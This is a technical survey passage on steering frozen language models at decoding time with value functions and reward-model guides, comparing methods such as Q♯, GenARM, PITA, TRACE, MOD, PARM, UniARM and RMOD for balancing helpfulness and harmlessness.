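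The tests used mathematics problems, where the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a Q♯ guide with 1 billion parameters raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 69.1% to 78.4%. A guide based on the average reward reached 77.8%. Across two base models and two problem sets, Q♯ beat the average-reward guide by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points, with less than half the KL divergence from the base model.

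The pattern makes sense when the reward is either 1 or 0. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the exact factor is 1 + p(exp(1/β) − 1) and the shortcut's factor is exp(p/β). Both increase with p, so both rules favour the same tokens, but to different degrees. At β = 0.1, which Zhou and colleagues use, the exact factor is 1.8 times as large for a token with p = 0.9 as for one with p = 0.5. The shortcut's factor is 55 times as large, which moves the output much further from the base model for little benefit. The two guides also differed in their losses and data collection, so the averaging may not explain the whole gap. When rewards take more than two values, the shortcut can also favour the wrong token, as in the two-branch case Zhou and colleagues construct.

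*MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) trains a small value model for each objective, in repeated rounds that gradually improve the guided system. During generation, it combines the value models using the user's weights. Carleton and colleagues report a better Pareto front than they got from separately fine-tuned models combined afterwards, or from a single value model that takes the preference vector as an input.

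### Scoring each token from preference pairs

All the value functions above need a reward or label for many complete answers. Xu and colleagues' ARM needs only preference pairs. In symbols, the reward it gives an answer is

r(x, y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t),

where π_r is a language model with trainable parameters. Xie and colleagues still used this definition in 2026. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with these sums in place of the rewards:

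loss = −log σ(β_r Σ_t log π_r(y_w,t | x, y_w,<t) − β_r Σ_t log π_r(y_l,t | x, y_l,<t)).

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the other one, and β_r is a fixed scale. During generation, the program multiplies each token's base probability by π_r(v | s)^(1/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This takes one pass through each model per token.

The two scales, β_r and β, multiply. In the main experiment, β_r was 0.05 and β was 1. The loss treats β_r times the sum as the Bradley-Terry reward, so β = 1 is equivalent to β = 0.05 on that reward's scale, which is strong steering.

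It might seem that a sum of log-probabilities could express only some rewards. Xu and colleagues prove that it can express all of them, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Given any reward r, set

π_r(y | x) = exp r(x, y) / Σ_z exp r(x, z),

where z runs over all possible answers. Then log π_r(y | x) equals r(x, y) minus a number that is the same for every answer to the prompt, and such a number changes neither the Bradley-Terry predictions nor the target distribution. They conclude that an ARM can guide a frozen model towards any distribution that an ordinary reward model can. The proof assumes that π_r can be any distribution at all, which no real network can guarantee. It also needs the sum over z to be finite, which a limit on the length of answers ensures.

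A more important gap between the theorem and the method is that the theorem is about complete answers, but the program samples one token at a time. Take the *a*/*b* example with β and β_r both set to 1, and suppose *a* has just one good ending and one ordinary ending. The two answers starting with *a* have exp(r) values of 10 and 1, and the answer starting with *b* has a value of 2, so the theorem's π_r gives them probabilities of 10/13, 1/13 and 2/13. The first token is then *a* with a probability of 11/13. Because the base model is indifferent between *a* and *b*, the guided system starts with *a* 85% of the time instead of the exact 49%, even though the ARM represents the reward perfectly.

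This happens because π_r adds up the endings after *a* without accounting for how rarely the base model writes the good one. The exact rule includes one more factor, the expected value, over the base model's completions, of π_r^(1/β) for the remaining tokens. Xu and colleagues omit this factor and use a token rule from earlier work on decoding with several language models at once.

A different ARM would produce the exact distribution here. It would give the first token *a* a probability of 0.49 and keep the same probabilities for the endings. But training on the preference pairs with this loss would not produce that ARM, because it gives *b* a higher score than the good answer that starts with *a* (0.51 against 0.44, as probabilities), whereas the people in the example prefer the good answer by five to one.

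The approximation does well in practice. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter ARM for one pass over the preference data, using a LoRA adapter. It won 48% of comparisons against DPO and lost 45%. Against ARGS, it won 65% and lost 26%, and was slightly faster. The adapters can be very small. When Chen and colleagues retrained these ARMs, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, they used adapters with a rank of only 4.

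### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *PITA*, also start from comparisons, but keep the average over the base model's completions. From a given prefix, the base model writes one greedy completion, which takes the most likely token at every step, and several random ones. A judge then decides whether each random completion is better than the greedy one. If P is the probability that a completion wins, the Bradley-Terry model implies that its odds of winning, P/(1 − P), equal exp(r − r_greedy). Substituting this into the exact rule gives

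E[exp(r/β) | s, v] = exp(r_greedy/β) · E[(P/(1 − P))^(1/β) | s, v].

The greedy completion starts from s, before the candidate token, so the first factor is the same for every v and cancels. The win probabilities therefore determine the exact next-token distribution, with no need to fit a reward model first.

The network learns with the same cross-entropy loss as a classifier, with o = 1 when the random completion wins. This brings back the averaging error in another form, because the program converts the network's predicted average win probability into odds, whereas the exact formula averages the odds. In the *a*/*b* example, let β be 1 and let the greedy answer have exp(r) = 1. After *a*, a completion wins with probability 0.91 one time in ten and 0.5 otherwise, which averages 0.54. The odds are then 1.18, so the probability of *a* is 1.18/3.18, or 0.37. This is even further from the exact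 value of 0.49 than the result of the shortcut with average rewards. Bobbili and colleagues describe the step as an approximation.

On GSM8K with Llama 3 8B, PITA reached 77.1%, close to the 78.4% that Q♯ reached with access to the correct answers. When Q♯ used a reward model fitted to preference pairs instead, it scored 67.2%, below the base model's 69.1%. This supports skipping the separate reward model. However, Bobbili and colleagues also found that the reward model's quality depended heavily on the amount of training data, so a better one might have closed the gap. PITA's KL divergence was 6.15, more than twice Q♯'s 2.65.

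Another test used a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a centre and the model must choose the one that reaches a given goal. A pretrained GPT-2 learns to pick a path at random. With five paths it was right 19.8% of the time, while PITA reached 99.7%, the average-reward guide 98.6% and Q♯ 97.0%. Fine-tuning with DPO reduced accuracy to zero. The average-reward guide did almost as well as PITA here, which fits the fact that a 1-or-0 reward leads both rules to favour the same tokens.

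PITA's data requirements are harder to meet than GenARM's. It needs new comparisons between completions from this particular base model, starting from prefixes that change as the guide improves, so a fixed archive of human choices isn't enough. On GSM8K, a language model made these comparisons. Having people make them would be slow and expensive.

### Calculating the average with a simpler model

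Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, replace the base model's future with one that is simple enough to calculate. They train a hidden Markov model (HMM) on text sampled from the base model. An HMM generates text by moving between hidden states. At each step, it picks a new state based only on the current one, then picks a token based only on the new state. The user's attribute, for example being non-toxic, comes from an equally simple classifier that gives every token x_i in the vocabulary a weight w(x_i) between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights:

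P(attribute | text) = w(x₁) · w(x₂) · … · w(x_n).

To fit the weights, Weng and colleagues need texts that an existing classifier has already scored. The loss for each text is

(log p_score − Σ_i log w(x_i))²,

where p_score is that classifier's probability that the text has the attribute. Working with logarithms penalises mistakes on toxic texts most heavily, because their probabilities of being non-toxic are close to zero.

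With these two simplifications, the program can quickly compute the average over all possible futures by working backwards from the end of the text. Suppose the HMM has a calm state, where tokens have an average weight of 1, and an angry state, where the average is 0.5. It stays in its current state 90% of the time. With one token left, the expected weight is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 from the calm state and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 from the angry one. With two tokens left, it is 0.9 × 1 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.88 from the calm state and, by the same method, 0.34 from the angry one. The program computes these values once for every state and position. While writing, it updates the probability of each state for each candidate token, uses these to calculate the expected attribute probability, and multiplies that by the token's base probability.

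The result is exact for the HMM, but its accuracy for the base model depends on how closely the two models match. The classifier is also crude because it ignores word order. Weng and colleagues found that neural classifiers matched the original scores clearly better.

Even so, TRACE reduced toxicity about as well as fine-tuning with DPO. GPT-2 Large wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation was 25.4% for the base model, 2.6% for both TRACE and DPO, and 37.1% for FUDGE with a neural classifier. The share of distinct two-word sequences, a measure of variety, was 0.87 for both TRACE and the base model, but 0.76 for DPO. The toxicity results suggest that a good estimate of how the text will continue can matter more than a sophisticated classifier.

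Once the HMM exists, a new attribute takes about ten seconds of training, and generation takes about 1.1 times as long as with the base model alone. Building the HMM takes the most computation. Weng and colleagues used 10 million samples for Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. Using 1 million gave slightly worse results, with toxic continuations for 3% of prompts instead of 2%.

### What happens when the base model changes

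Under the exact rule, the guide depends on the frozen base model even though the two are separate, because the rule averages over the base model's completions. In the *a*/*b* example, suppose a better base model produces the good ending after *a* half the time. The rewards of the answers haven't changed, but the expected exp(r/β) after *a* rises from 1.9 to 5.5, and the exact probability of *a* rises from 0.49 to 0.73. A guide trained on the old base model would still use 1.9 for *a*.

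The table shows how far each method depends on the base model.

| Method | Main training data | What a new base model requires |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE (Yang and Klein) | Labelled texts, cut at every token | New texts from that model |
| Value regression (Mudgal and colleagues) | Answers with rewards | New answers, or new next-token probabilities for CD-Q |
| Q♯ (Zhou and colleagues) | Completions by the base model, with rewards | New completions |
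| ARM (Xu and colleagues) | Preference pairs | No retraining |
| PITA (Bobbili and colleagues) | Comparisons of the base model's completions | New completions and judgements |
| TRACE (Weng and colleagues) | Samples from the base model and scored texts | A new HMM, but the same classifier |

The last column gives what an accurate estimate would require. An old guide may still work reasonably well, as long as both models split text into the same tokens. Yang and Klein mention this condition for FUDGE, since a score for one model's tokens cannot be applied directly to a model with a different vocabulary.

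The ARM's loss does not include the base model, so the ARM does not need retraining when the base model changes. For the same reason, its scores cannot reflect how a particular base model is likely to finish an answer, which causes the error in the *a*/*b* example.

Mudgal and colleagues tested transfer directly by training value functions for the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family and using them, without retraining, to guide larger models in the family. One test rewarded longer answers and the other helpful and harmless ones. In both, the guided system did about as well as best-of-N, which draws N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't show how much a value function trained for the larger model would have added. They also applied a value function to a DPO fine-tuned version of the base model it was trained for. With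 8 candidate blocks of text at each step, this combination did as well as the original model did with 32.

Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter ARM from a model in the Tulu 2 family and used it to guide the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. At every size, it beat both ARGS and best-of-N with 16 answers. At 70 billion parameters, it closed more than 70% of the gap between the base model and a version fine-tuned with DPO. All the models again came from one family and had much of their training in common, so a base model from a different developer would be a harder test.

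Zhou and colleagues also paired a small guide with a large base model. Their 1-billion-parameter guide raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 60.6% to 63.1%. Their procedure trains the guide on completions by the model it will steer, so the 70-billion-parameter model still had to write the training data. The result therefore does not test whether a guide transfers to other models.

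## Combining preferences when the user states the weights

When the user supplies a preference vector, the simplest approach is to train one ARM for each objective and let the weights set how strongly each one steers. The target distribution contains a weighted sum of rewards, and an ARM's reward is a sum of log-probabilities. Substituting one into the other gives the rule that Xu and colleagues apply at every token:

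π(v | s) ∝ π_base(v | s) · π₁(v | s)^(α₁/β) · … · π_k(v | s)^(α_k/β),

where s is the text so far, v is a candidate token and π_i is the ARM for objective i. Suppose the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 60% as the first word and "Sorry" 40%. The helpfulness ARM gives them 80% and 20%, and the harmlessness ARM 10% and 90%. With β = 1 and equal weights, both products are 0.17, so each word gets 50%. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, "Sure" gets 75%.

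Xu and colleagues tested this with two 7-billion-parameter ARMs and Alpaca-7B, a base model of the same size. GPT-4 compared the answers to 500 prompts with the base model's own answers, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The resulting trade-off between the two was better than that of Rewarded Soups, the weight-averaging method of Rame and colleagues, and about as good as that of reinforcement learning with a new training run for each weighting. One prompt was a request for instructions on posting a tweet that looks as if it came from the president. A model tuned for helpfulness gave instructions, and a model tuned for harmlessness refused. With equal coefficients, the guided model advised against it and suggested a parody account.

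Lin and colleagues point out two drawbacks of using separate ARMs. Every ARM has to run for every token, so each objective adds another model to run during generation. Each ARM also learns from the labels for only one objective, so it isn't trained to resolve conflicts between objectives. *MATO* (2026) adds that obtaining token-level reward models takes considerable resources as users' preferences change and new objectives emerge. Separate ARMs still have an advantage here, because the existing ones remain usable when a new objective is added, while a joint guide needs further training.

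### Steering with small tuned models

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), the method of Shi and colleagues, starts from copies of the base model, each tuned for one objective. If the tuning is perfect, copy i is the target distribution for its own reward:

π_i(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(r_i(x, y)/β).

Raising each copy to the power α_i and multiplying the results gives

π₁^(α₁) · … · π_k^(α_k) ∝ π_base^(α₁ + … + α_k) · exp((α₁r₁ + … + α_k r_k)/β).

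The weights sum to 1, so the base model appears exactly once, and the right-hand side is the target for the weighted reward. MOD therefore needs no reward model during generation and no new training for a new preference vector. The result is exact for whole responses, but the program applies it one token at a time, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge may lower response quality.

With three equally weighted objectives, MOD achieved 12.8% more reward overall than averaging the copies' parameters. The tuned models can also differ in size if they share a tokeniser. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models tuned for safety and general quality. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1 on a coding test, while the coding model alone scored 41.7. With nearly equal weights, the mixture scored 22.0, lower than any of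 the three models alone.

MOD as described so far changes the large model, but the same algebra works with a frozen one. Let π_S be a small untuned model and π_S,i the version tuned for objective i. Dividing the tuned version by the untuned one cancels the small model's general language habits and leaves the preference, exp(r_i/β), up to a constant. Multiplying the large model by these ratios, each raised to the power α_i, gives the weak-to-strong variant:

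π(v | s) ∝ π_base(v | s) · π_S,1(v | s)^(α₁) · … · π_S,k(v | s)^(α_k) / π_S(v | s).

Suppose the small model gives a token a probability of 0.2, its helpful version 0.4 and its harmless version 0.1. Dividing each version's probability by the small model's gives ratios of 2 and 0.5. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the large model's probability for the token is multiplied by 2^0.75 × 0.5^0.25 = 1.41 before rescaling. With equal weights, the ratios cancel and the factor is 1. The ARM rule doesn't need this division because an ARM's training uses the log-probability itself as the reward.

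Chen, Xiong and He (2025), in *MPAW*, also guide a large model by combining small models aligned to separate objectives. They report that the quality nearly matches that of multi-objective reinforcement learning on the large model.

Shi and colleagues also tried negative weights, using tuned copies of Alpaca-7B. The derivation only requires the weights to sum to 1, so 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness are allowed. These weights lowered the average harmlessness score from −8.26 to −13.47, and at more extreme weights the system gave advice on burning down a house. Anyone who can set the weights can therefore use a model tuned for harmlessness to produce harmful answers.

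### One guide that reads the preference vector

PARM, the method of Lin and colleagues, replaces the separate ARMs with one ARM that changes with the preference vector. It does this through an extension of LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to a frozen one. The number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A, is the rank r, often 8 or less. If b_i is the i-th column of B and a_i is the i-th row of A, written as a column, then

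BA = b₁a₁ᵀ + … + b_r a_rᵀ.

Each term is a matrix of the full size, and the update is the sum of r of them. PARM inserts a small r × r matrix W(α) in the middle:

B W(α) A = Σ_i Σ_j w_ij(α) b_i a_jᵀ.

Now every column of B pairs with every row of A, which makes r² terms. Lin and colleagues prove that these terms are linearly independent. Suppose some combination Σ c_ij b_i a_jᵀ is zero. Since the columns b_i are independent, the sum Σ_j c_ij a_j must be zero for each i. Since the rows a_j are independent, every c_ij must then be zero. With r = 4, the preference vector can act on 16 independent directions, compared with 4 if it rescaled the terms of an ordinary LoRA update.

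Lin and colleagues conclude that the new form is more expressive, but this holds only when all users share the same B and A. For any single preference vector, multiplying B by W(α) gives an ordinary LoRA update of the same rank. The user also controls far fewer than r² directions. A linear layer computes W(α) from the user's weights, so with two objectives, moving from one extreme to the other moves W(α) along a straight line, which training can choose from a larger space.

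PARM splits the update into a part that all users share and a part that depends on their preferences:

B₁W₁A₁ + B₂W₂(α)A₂.

Both parts have rank 4 in the experiments. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and two objectives, they contain 65,584 trainable parameters. A single LoRA adapter of rank 8 has 65,536, and separate ARMs would need two of these adapters, or 131,072 parameters.

Each training step draws a random preference vector, computes the corresponding ARM and takes a batch of comparisons for every objective. It then minimises the sum of the usual ARM losses, each multiplied by its weight. Consider two answers with opposite labels, where the first is more helpful and the second more harmless. If d is the first answer's reward lead, the loss is

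−α₁ log σ(d) − α₂ log σ(−d).

When the two objectives favor different answers, the weighted loss is lowest at σ(d) = α₁, where d is the helpful answer's lead in the guide's scores and α₁ is the weight on helpfulness. At weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the guide learns to prefer the helpful answer with a probability of 75%, which is a lead of 1.1 points. At equal weights, it learns no preference between them. When one answer wins on both objectives, both labels favor that answer at every weighting.

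This trade-off differs from the weighted sum in the target distribution because the loss averages probabilities rather than rewards. Suppose one answer leads another by 1 point on helpfulness and trails it by 4 on harmlessness. At equal weights, the weighted sum of these differences is −1.5, so the answer should win 18% of the time. Its win probabilities on the separate objectives are 73% and 2%, which average 37%, equivalent to a reward difference of −0.5. A severe harm therefore counts for less than it would in the weighted sum, because a probability cannot fall below zero however bad the answer is.

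### Scaling and shifting shared features

Xie and colleagues argue that PARM's shared part can pick up features specific to one objective, and that its preference-specific part can mix features of different objectives. Their method, UniARM, computes a single set of features for all users, and the preference vector changes only how strongly each feature counts.

For an input h, the shared features are h′ = (W_base + B₁W₁A₁)h. UniARM also converts a short description of each objective, such as "The response should be cheerful and amusing", into a vector o_i. The user's weights combine these into a mixed preference vector, o′ = α₁o₁ + … + α_k o_k. Two small low-rank modules turn o′ into a scaling vector γ and a shift vector η, and the output is

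(1 + γ) ⊙ h′ + η,

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. For example, a feature with a value of 2 becomes 1.5 × 2 − 1 = 2 if γ is 0.5 and η is −1, and 0 if γ is −0.5 and η is −1. The added 1 leaves the features unscaled when γ is near zero, which keeps early training stable. Once the user has chosen the weights, the program can fold the scaling and shift into the guide's own parameters, so they add no time per token.

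The training loss has a local and a global part:

Σ_i α_i · loss(D_i) + λ · loss(D_α).

The local part is the same weighted sum that PARM uses, with D_i containing the comparisons for objective i. For the global part, reward models score both answers on every objective, and the answer with the higher weighted score is labelled as preferred in D_α. This partly makes up for the information about severity that the local part loses. In the example with leads of 1 and −4 points, the less harmful answer gets the global label at equal weights.

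### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

Xie and colleagues compared five methods on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a dataset of answers to often dangerous questions with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained on 8,000 examples and tested on 1,500. The three guided methods left Alpaca-7B frozen, while Rewarded Soups and MOD combined two tuned copies of it. They tested each method with 11 preference vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, and scored the answers with two existing reward models. They also used the same 7-billion-parameter guides to steer a frozen Alpaca-65B.

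| Method | HV, 7B base | MIP, 7B base | HV, 65B base | MIP, 65B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 68.54 | 1.61 | – | – |
| MOD | 88.73 | 2.36 | – | – |
| GenARM | 97.68 | 1.78 | 111.72 | 1.99 |
| PARM | 108.95 | 2.75 | 120.85 | 3.52 |
| UniARM | 129.16 | 3.58 | 131.81 | 3.76 |

GenARM's separate guides had a higher HV than MOD but a lower MIP, as in the earlier test by Lin and colleagues, who attributed the lower MIP to the guides' separate training. That cannot be the whole explanation, because MOD's two copies also trained separately, with the same adapter settings and for the same single pass over the data. The frozen version of MOD provides even clearer evidence that separately trained models can follow a user's weights fairly well. When Lin and colleagues used small tuned models to steer Alpaca-65B, MOD had an MIP of 2.94 and GenARM 1.81, although GenARM again had the higher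 HV (114.76 against 96.57).

A mismatch of scale may be part of the problem. In their experiment, Xu and colleagues kept the helpfulness coefficient plus 0.2 times the harmlessness coefficient equal to 1, rather than their plain sum, so the harmlessness coefficient could go up to 5. Lin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues report no such correction. If their harmlessness guide was similarly weak, GenARM would have steered too little towards harmlessness at most of the 11 vectors.

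PARM and UniARM also trained for longer than GenARM, making two passes over the data instead of one. GenARM's results also vary between runs. Its MIP was 0.80 in Lin and colleagues' experiment and 1.78 in Xie and colleagues', though the HVs were within 2% of each other.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite order when they ran three of the methods on the same dataset and base model. MOD had an HV of 114.05, GenARM 110.66 and PARM 102.64, with almost identical MIPs. GenARM also beat PARM on Alpaca-65B, by 262.23 to 221.96. They plotted helpfulness weights only from 0.1 to 0.8, and leaving out the extremes may have affected the ranking. So it is not well established that a joint guide beats separate ones on this task.

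The evidence that UniARM outperforms PARM comes from one research group, but comparing versions of UniARM helps explain the gain. With the same number of trainable parameters and no global loss, UniARM had an HV of 123.53 and an MIP of 3.23. The new architecture therefore accounts for about 70% of the gain in HV over PARM, and the global loss for the rest. Removing the shared adapter and giving all the rank to the scaling and shifting lowered the HV to 99.52, below PARM's. The scaling and shifting seem to work only if the guide has also learned good features to modulate.

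Lin and colleagues ran a similar test of PARM. With a simpler adapter, in which W is diagonal and each weight scales a single entry, HV was 101.81 and MIP was 1.62. Using a full preference-dependent matrix for W raised these to 104.42 and 2.38, and adding the shared part raised them to 113.38 and 2.59. The full matrix therefore mainly helped the guide follow the weights, while the shared part improved the range of trade-offs.

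Average scores can hide abrupt changes in individual answers. Xie and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asked how to vandalise a classroom. As the helpfulness weight fell from 1 to 0.5, the harmlessness score of PARM's answers stayed between −38 and −32, so a user would have had little control over harmlessness in that range. The score then jumped to −5.6 at a weight of 0.4. UniARM's score rose from −44 to −16 as the weight fell from 1 to 0.5, and reached 6 at 0.4. This is a single example chosen by the researchers, but it is consistent with the more even spacing of UniARM's results along the front.

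The larger base model improved all three guided methods, but UniARM's HV rose by only 2%, compared with 11% for PARM. UniARM's lead in MIP shrank from 30% to 7%.

### Three objectives and the time they take

A second experiment by Xie and colleagues added humour to the preferences. They trained guides from Tulu-2-7B on 10,000 dialogues and used them to steer Tulu-2-13B. The last two columns give the time to generate 128 tokens on one A800 graphics processor and the number of trainable parameters.

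| Method | HV | MIP | Time | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 97.37 | 1.07 | 18.61 s | 18.87 million |
| PARM | 119.16 | 1.21 | 8.69 s | 6.29 million |
| UniARM | 125.62 | 1.34 | 8.69 s | 6.29 million |

Using one guide instead of three cut generation time by 53%. The saving was less than two thirds because the base model still has to run. It also depends on the relative sizes of the models. When Lin and colleagues used 1.1-billion-parameter guides to steer a 7-billion-parameter model, GenARM took 48.39 seconds to generate 512 tokens and PARM took 38.96. This saving was only 19% because the small guides take little time to run. MOD's frozen version took 58.98 seconds.

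PARM's quality advantage over GenARM was much larger in that test, with an HV of 82.12 against 44.38 and an MIP of 1.42 against 0.93. All the guides were trained for one pass over the data, so extra training time does not explain this gap.

Both groups used 36 preference vectors, but 30 of them gave at least one objective a weight of zero, so only six tested a trade-off among all three objectives. The results therefore mostly describe how the guides balance two objectives at a time.

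### When the weights do not mean what they appear to mean

A weight multiplies a reward, so its effect depends on how much that reward varies. If harmlessness scores vary four times as much as helpfulness scores, equal weights give harmlessness 80% of the influence. *ParetoSlider* (2026), a paper on image generators, proves that adding raw rewards with unequal variances distorts the requested ratio in this way.

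The scores in the safety experiment have this problem. In the classroom example, UniARM's most harmful answer scored 14.4 on helpfulness and −44.3 on harmlessness. A later answer, which advised against vandalism and suggested decorating the room, scored 1.6 and 17.0. The two differ by 13 points on helpfulness and 61 on harmlessness. At equal weights, harmlessness therefore counts almost five times as much as helpfulness, and the harmful answer gets the higher combined score only if the weight on helpfulness is above 0.83.

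The usual remedy is to rescale the rewards before adding them. *GDPO* (2026) does this during reinforcement learning by normalising each reward separately within a group of answers. One can also rescale each reward using its minimum and maximum, but these have to be known in advance. *Which Preferences to Train On?* avoids needing them by scoring each answer relative to the others in its batch, and finds that both approaches give similar fronts. With a frozen model and separate guides, one could divide each exponent α_i by the spread of that guide's rewards on a sample of answers.

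Some kinds of normalisation do not help with weighted sums. *MPO* (2025) uses an operator from Rafailov and colleagues that subtracts a constant from all the rewards for a given prompt. This makes reward levels easier to compare across objectives, which matters for methods that protect the lowest-scoring objective. In a weighted sum, it does not change the spread of the rewards or the target distribution.

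Equalising the spreads can also be wrong. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) proves that if the objectives already share a meaningful scale, normalising them separately shifts every preference vector except those that put all the weight on one objective. Bradley-Terry rewards arguably share such a scale, since a response that scores one point higher than another always has a 73% chance of being preferred under the model. Harmlessness scores may vary more because people agree more strongly about harm, and rescaling would lose that information. The user's weights are therefore ambiguous unless it is specified whether they apply to reward points or to standardised rewards.

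In a weighted sum, helpfulness can offset harm even if the scores are perfectly scaled. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) criticises such sums for treating safety as interchangeable with helpfulness. In the classroom example, a helpfulness weight of 0.85 gives the instructions for vandalism a total of 5.6 and the harmless alternative 3.9. A user who asks for 15% harmlessness may expect a somewhat cautious answer, but the answer with the higher total shows no caution at all.

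Weighted sums can also miss balanced answers. Suppose three answers have rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). If the weights add up to 1, the balanced answer always scores 0.4 and one of the others always scores at least 0.5, so no choice of weights makes the balanced answer the best. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes this as a general failure to reach the parts of a Pareto front that curve inwards. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) limits the objection to systems that always make the same choice. A system that chooses at random can pick each extreme answer half the time and average (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the balanced answer on both objectives.

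That defence works for averages, but a user reads one answer at a time. Alternating between a harmful answer and a useless refusal is a poor substitute for a reply that is moderately helpful and safe. The target distribution reduces the problem because it gives all three answers some probability. If the base model assigns them equal probability and the weights are equal, the balanced answer has a probability of 31% at β = 1 but only 6% at β = 0.05, so strong steering brings the problem back.

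Chen and colleagues argue that adding the rewards can hide conflicts between objectives, and propose an alternative called CAGE, a game in which the objectives are the players. For each of the 50 most likely next tokens, every objective contributes an incentive between zero and its weighted reward. The method then multiplies each token's base-model probability by exp(total incentive/τ), where τ plays the role of β. An objective's payoff is its weighted reward minus its incentive, averaged over the resulting token distribution. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the incentives until no objective could improve its payoff by changing only its own incentives.

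In the safety test, CAGE had an HV of 261.26, more than twice that of any other method. In a three-objective test against GenARM, the HVs were almost the same, at 7.26 and 7.17. The CAGE paper's theorem also shows that the game's outcome still maximises a weighted sum of the rewards, minus one penalty for KL divergence from the base model and another for pushing any token far below its base probability. The large gain in the safety test therefore probably comes from different regularisation or steering strength.

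## Choosing the weights when nobody states them or one objective must not fail

All the rules in the previous section need the user to state weights. Users often don't, and those who do may not know how much weight harmlessness needs on a particular question. For instance, in the three-answer example with β = 1, equal weights give an average reward of 1.28 for helpfulness but −0.14 for harmlessness, because the most harmful answer, A, still appears 38% of the time.

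### Raising the worst objective

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, steer a frozen model so that its lowest-scoring objective does as well as possible. Their method, RMOD, needs no weights from the user. It looks for the distribution π that solves

max over π, min over w of [Σ_i w_i V_i(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_base)].

Here π is the policy for the next block of text, V_i(π) is the average reward that a value function predicts for objective i, and w is a weight vector that the method chooses itself. For any given π, the minimum over w puts all the weight on the objective with the lowest V_i. The expression in brackets therefore becomes the lowest V_i minus the usual penalty for diverging from the base model.

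Searching directly over distributions of text would be hopeless, but the problem reduces to a search over a handful of weights. The expression is linear in w and concave in π, so the minimax theorem allows us to swap the maximum and the minimum. With w fixed, maximising over π is then the ordinary problem for a weighted reward. Its solution is the usual target distribution, and its value is β log Z(w). This leaves

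min over w of β log Σ_z π_base(z) exp(Σ_i w_i V_i(z)/β),

where z runs over the possible blocks. This function is convex in w, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. There is only one unknown per objective.

The slope of the function with respect to w_i is the expected value of objective i under the steered distribution. If two objectives had positive weight but different expected values, shifting weight from the higher to the lower would reduce the function. At the minimum, all objectives with positive weight therefore have the same expected value, and those with zero weight have an expected value at least as high.

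In the three-answer example, let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on harmlessness. At β = 1,

Z(w) = 0.6 · e^(4w−2) + 0.3 · e + 0.1 · e^(1−w).

Its slope at w = 0 is 2.4e^(−2) − 0.1e, or about 0.05. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so the minimum is at w = 0 and all the weight goes to harmlessness. A then has a probability of 7%, B 70% and C 23%. The expected rewards are 0.84 for helpfulness and 0.79 for harmlessness. Harmlessness is still lower, so there is no reason to give helpfulness any weight. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.64, compared with 0.11 under equal weights.

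With stronger steering, the two rules nearly agree because both favor B, which is good on both objectives. At β = 0.25, the worst-case weight on helpfulness is 0.44 and both expected rewards are 0.96, while equal weights give expected rewards of 0.99 and 0.90.

### The block-by-block algorithm

RMOD cannot sum over every possible block, so it works with samples:

1. The base model writes K candidate blocks of B tokens each, for example 16 blocks of 16 tokens.
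2. The value functions score every block on every objective.
3. Starting from equal weights, the program repeatedly lowers the weights of objectives that score well across the candidates and so raises the relative weight of the others.
4. It keeps the block with the highest weighted value, adds it to the answer and returns to the first step.

The shortcuts change the result in ways the derivation does not predict. Son and colleagues find that weak steering leaves the weights nearly equal and strong steering concentrates them on one objective. The exact solution of the three-answer example does the opposite. A likely reason is that the program starts from equal weights and updates them in steps proportional to 1/β, so under weak steering it stops before the weights have moved far.

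The last step also protects less than the name "worst case" suggests. If three equally likely blocks have the values from the earlier weighted-sum example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), the worst-case weights are equal by symmetry. The program then picks (1, 0) or (0, 1), which leaves one objective at 0. The exact solution would choose between the blocks at random, which protects each objective only on average.

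### Results with two to ten objectives

The experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with value functions built on GPT-2. On a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, RMOD reached a worst-case reward of 1.27. The same algorithm with equal weights reached 1.12, and a copy of the model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on equally weighted rewards reached 0.78.

The difference was smaller when GPT-4o judged the answers. It scored each answer separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and an answer won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower of the base model's two scores. RMOD won 59.1% of the time and equal weights won 57.6%. With 1,024 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gap could easily be chance.

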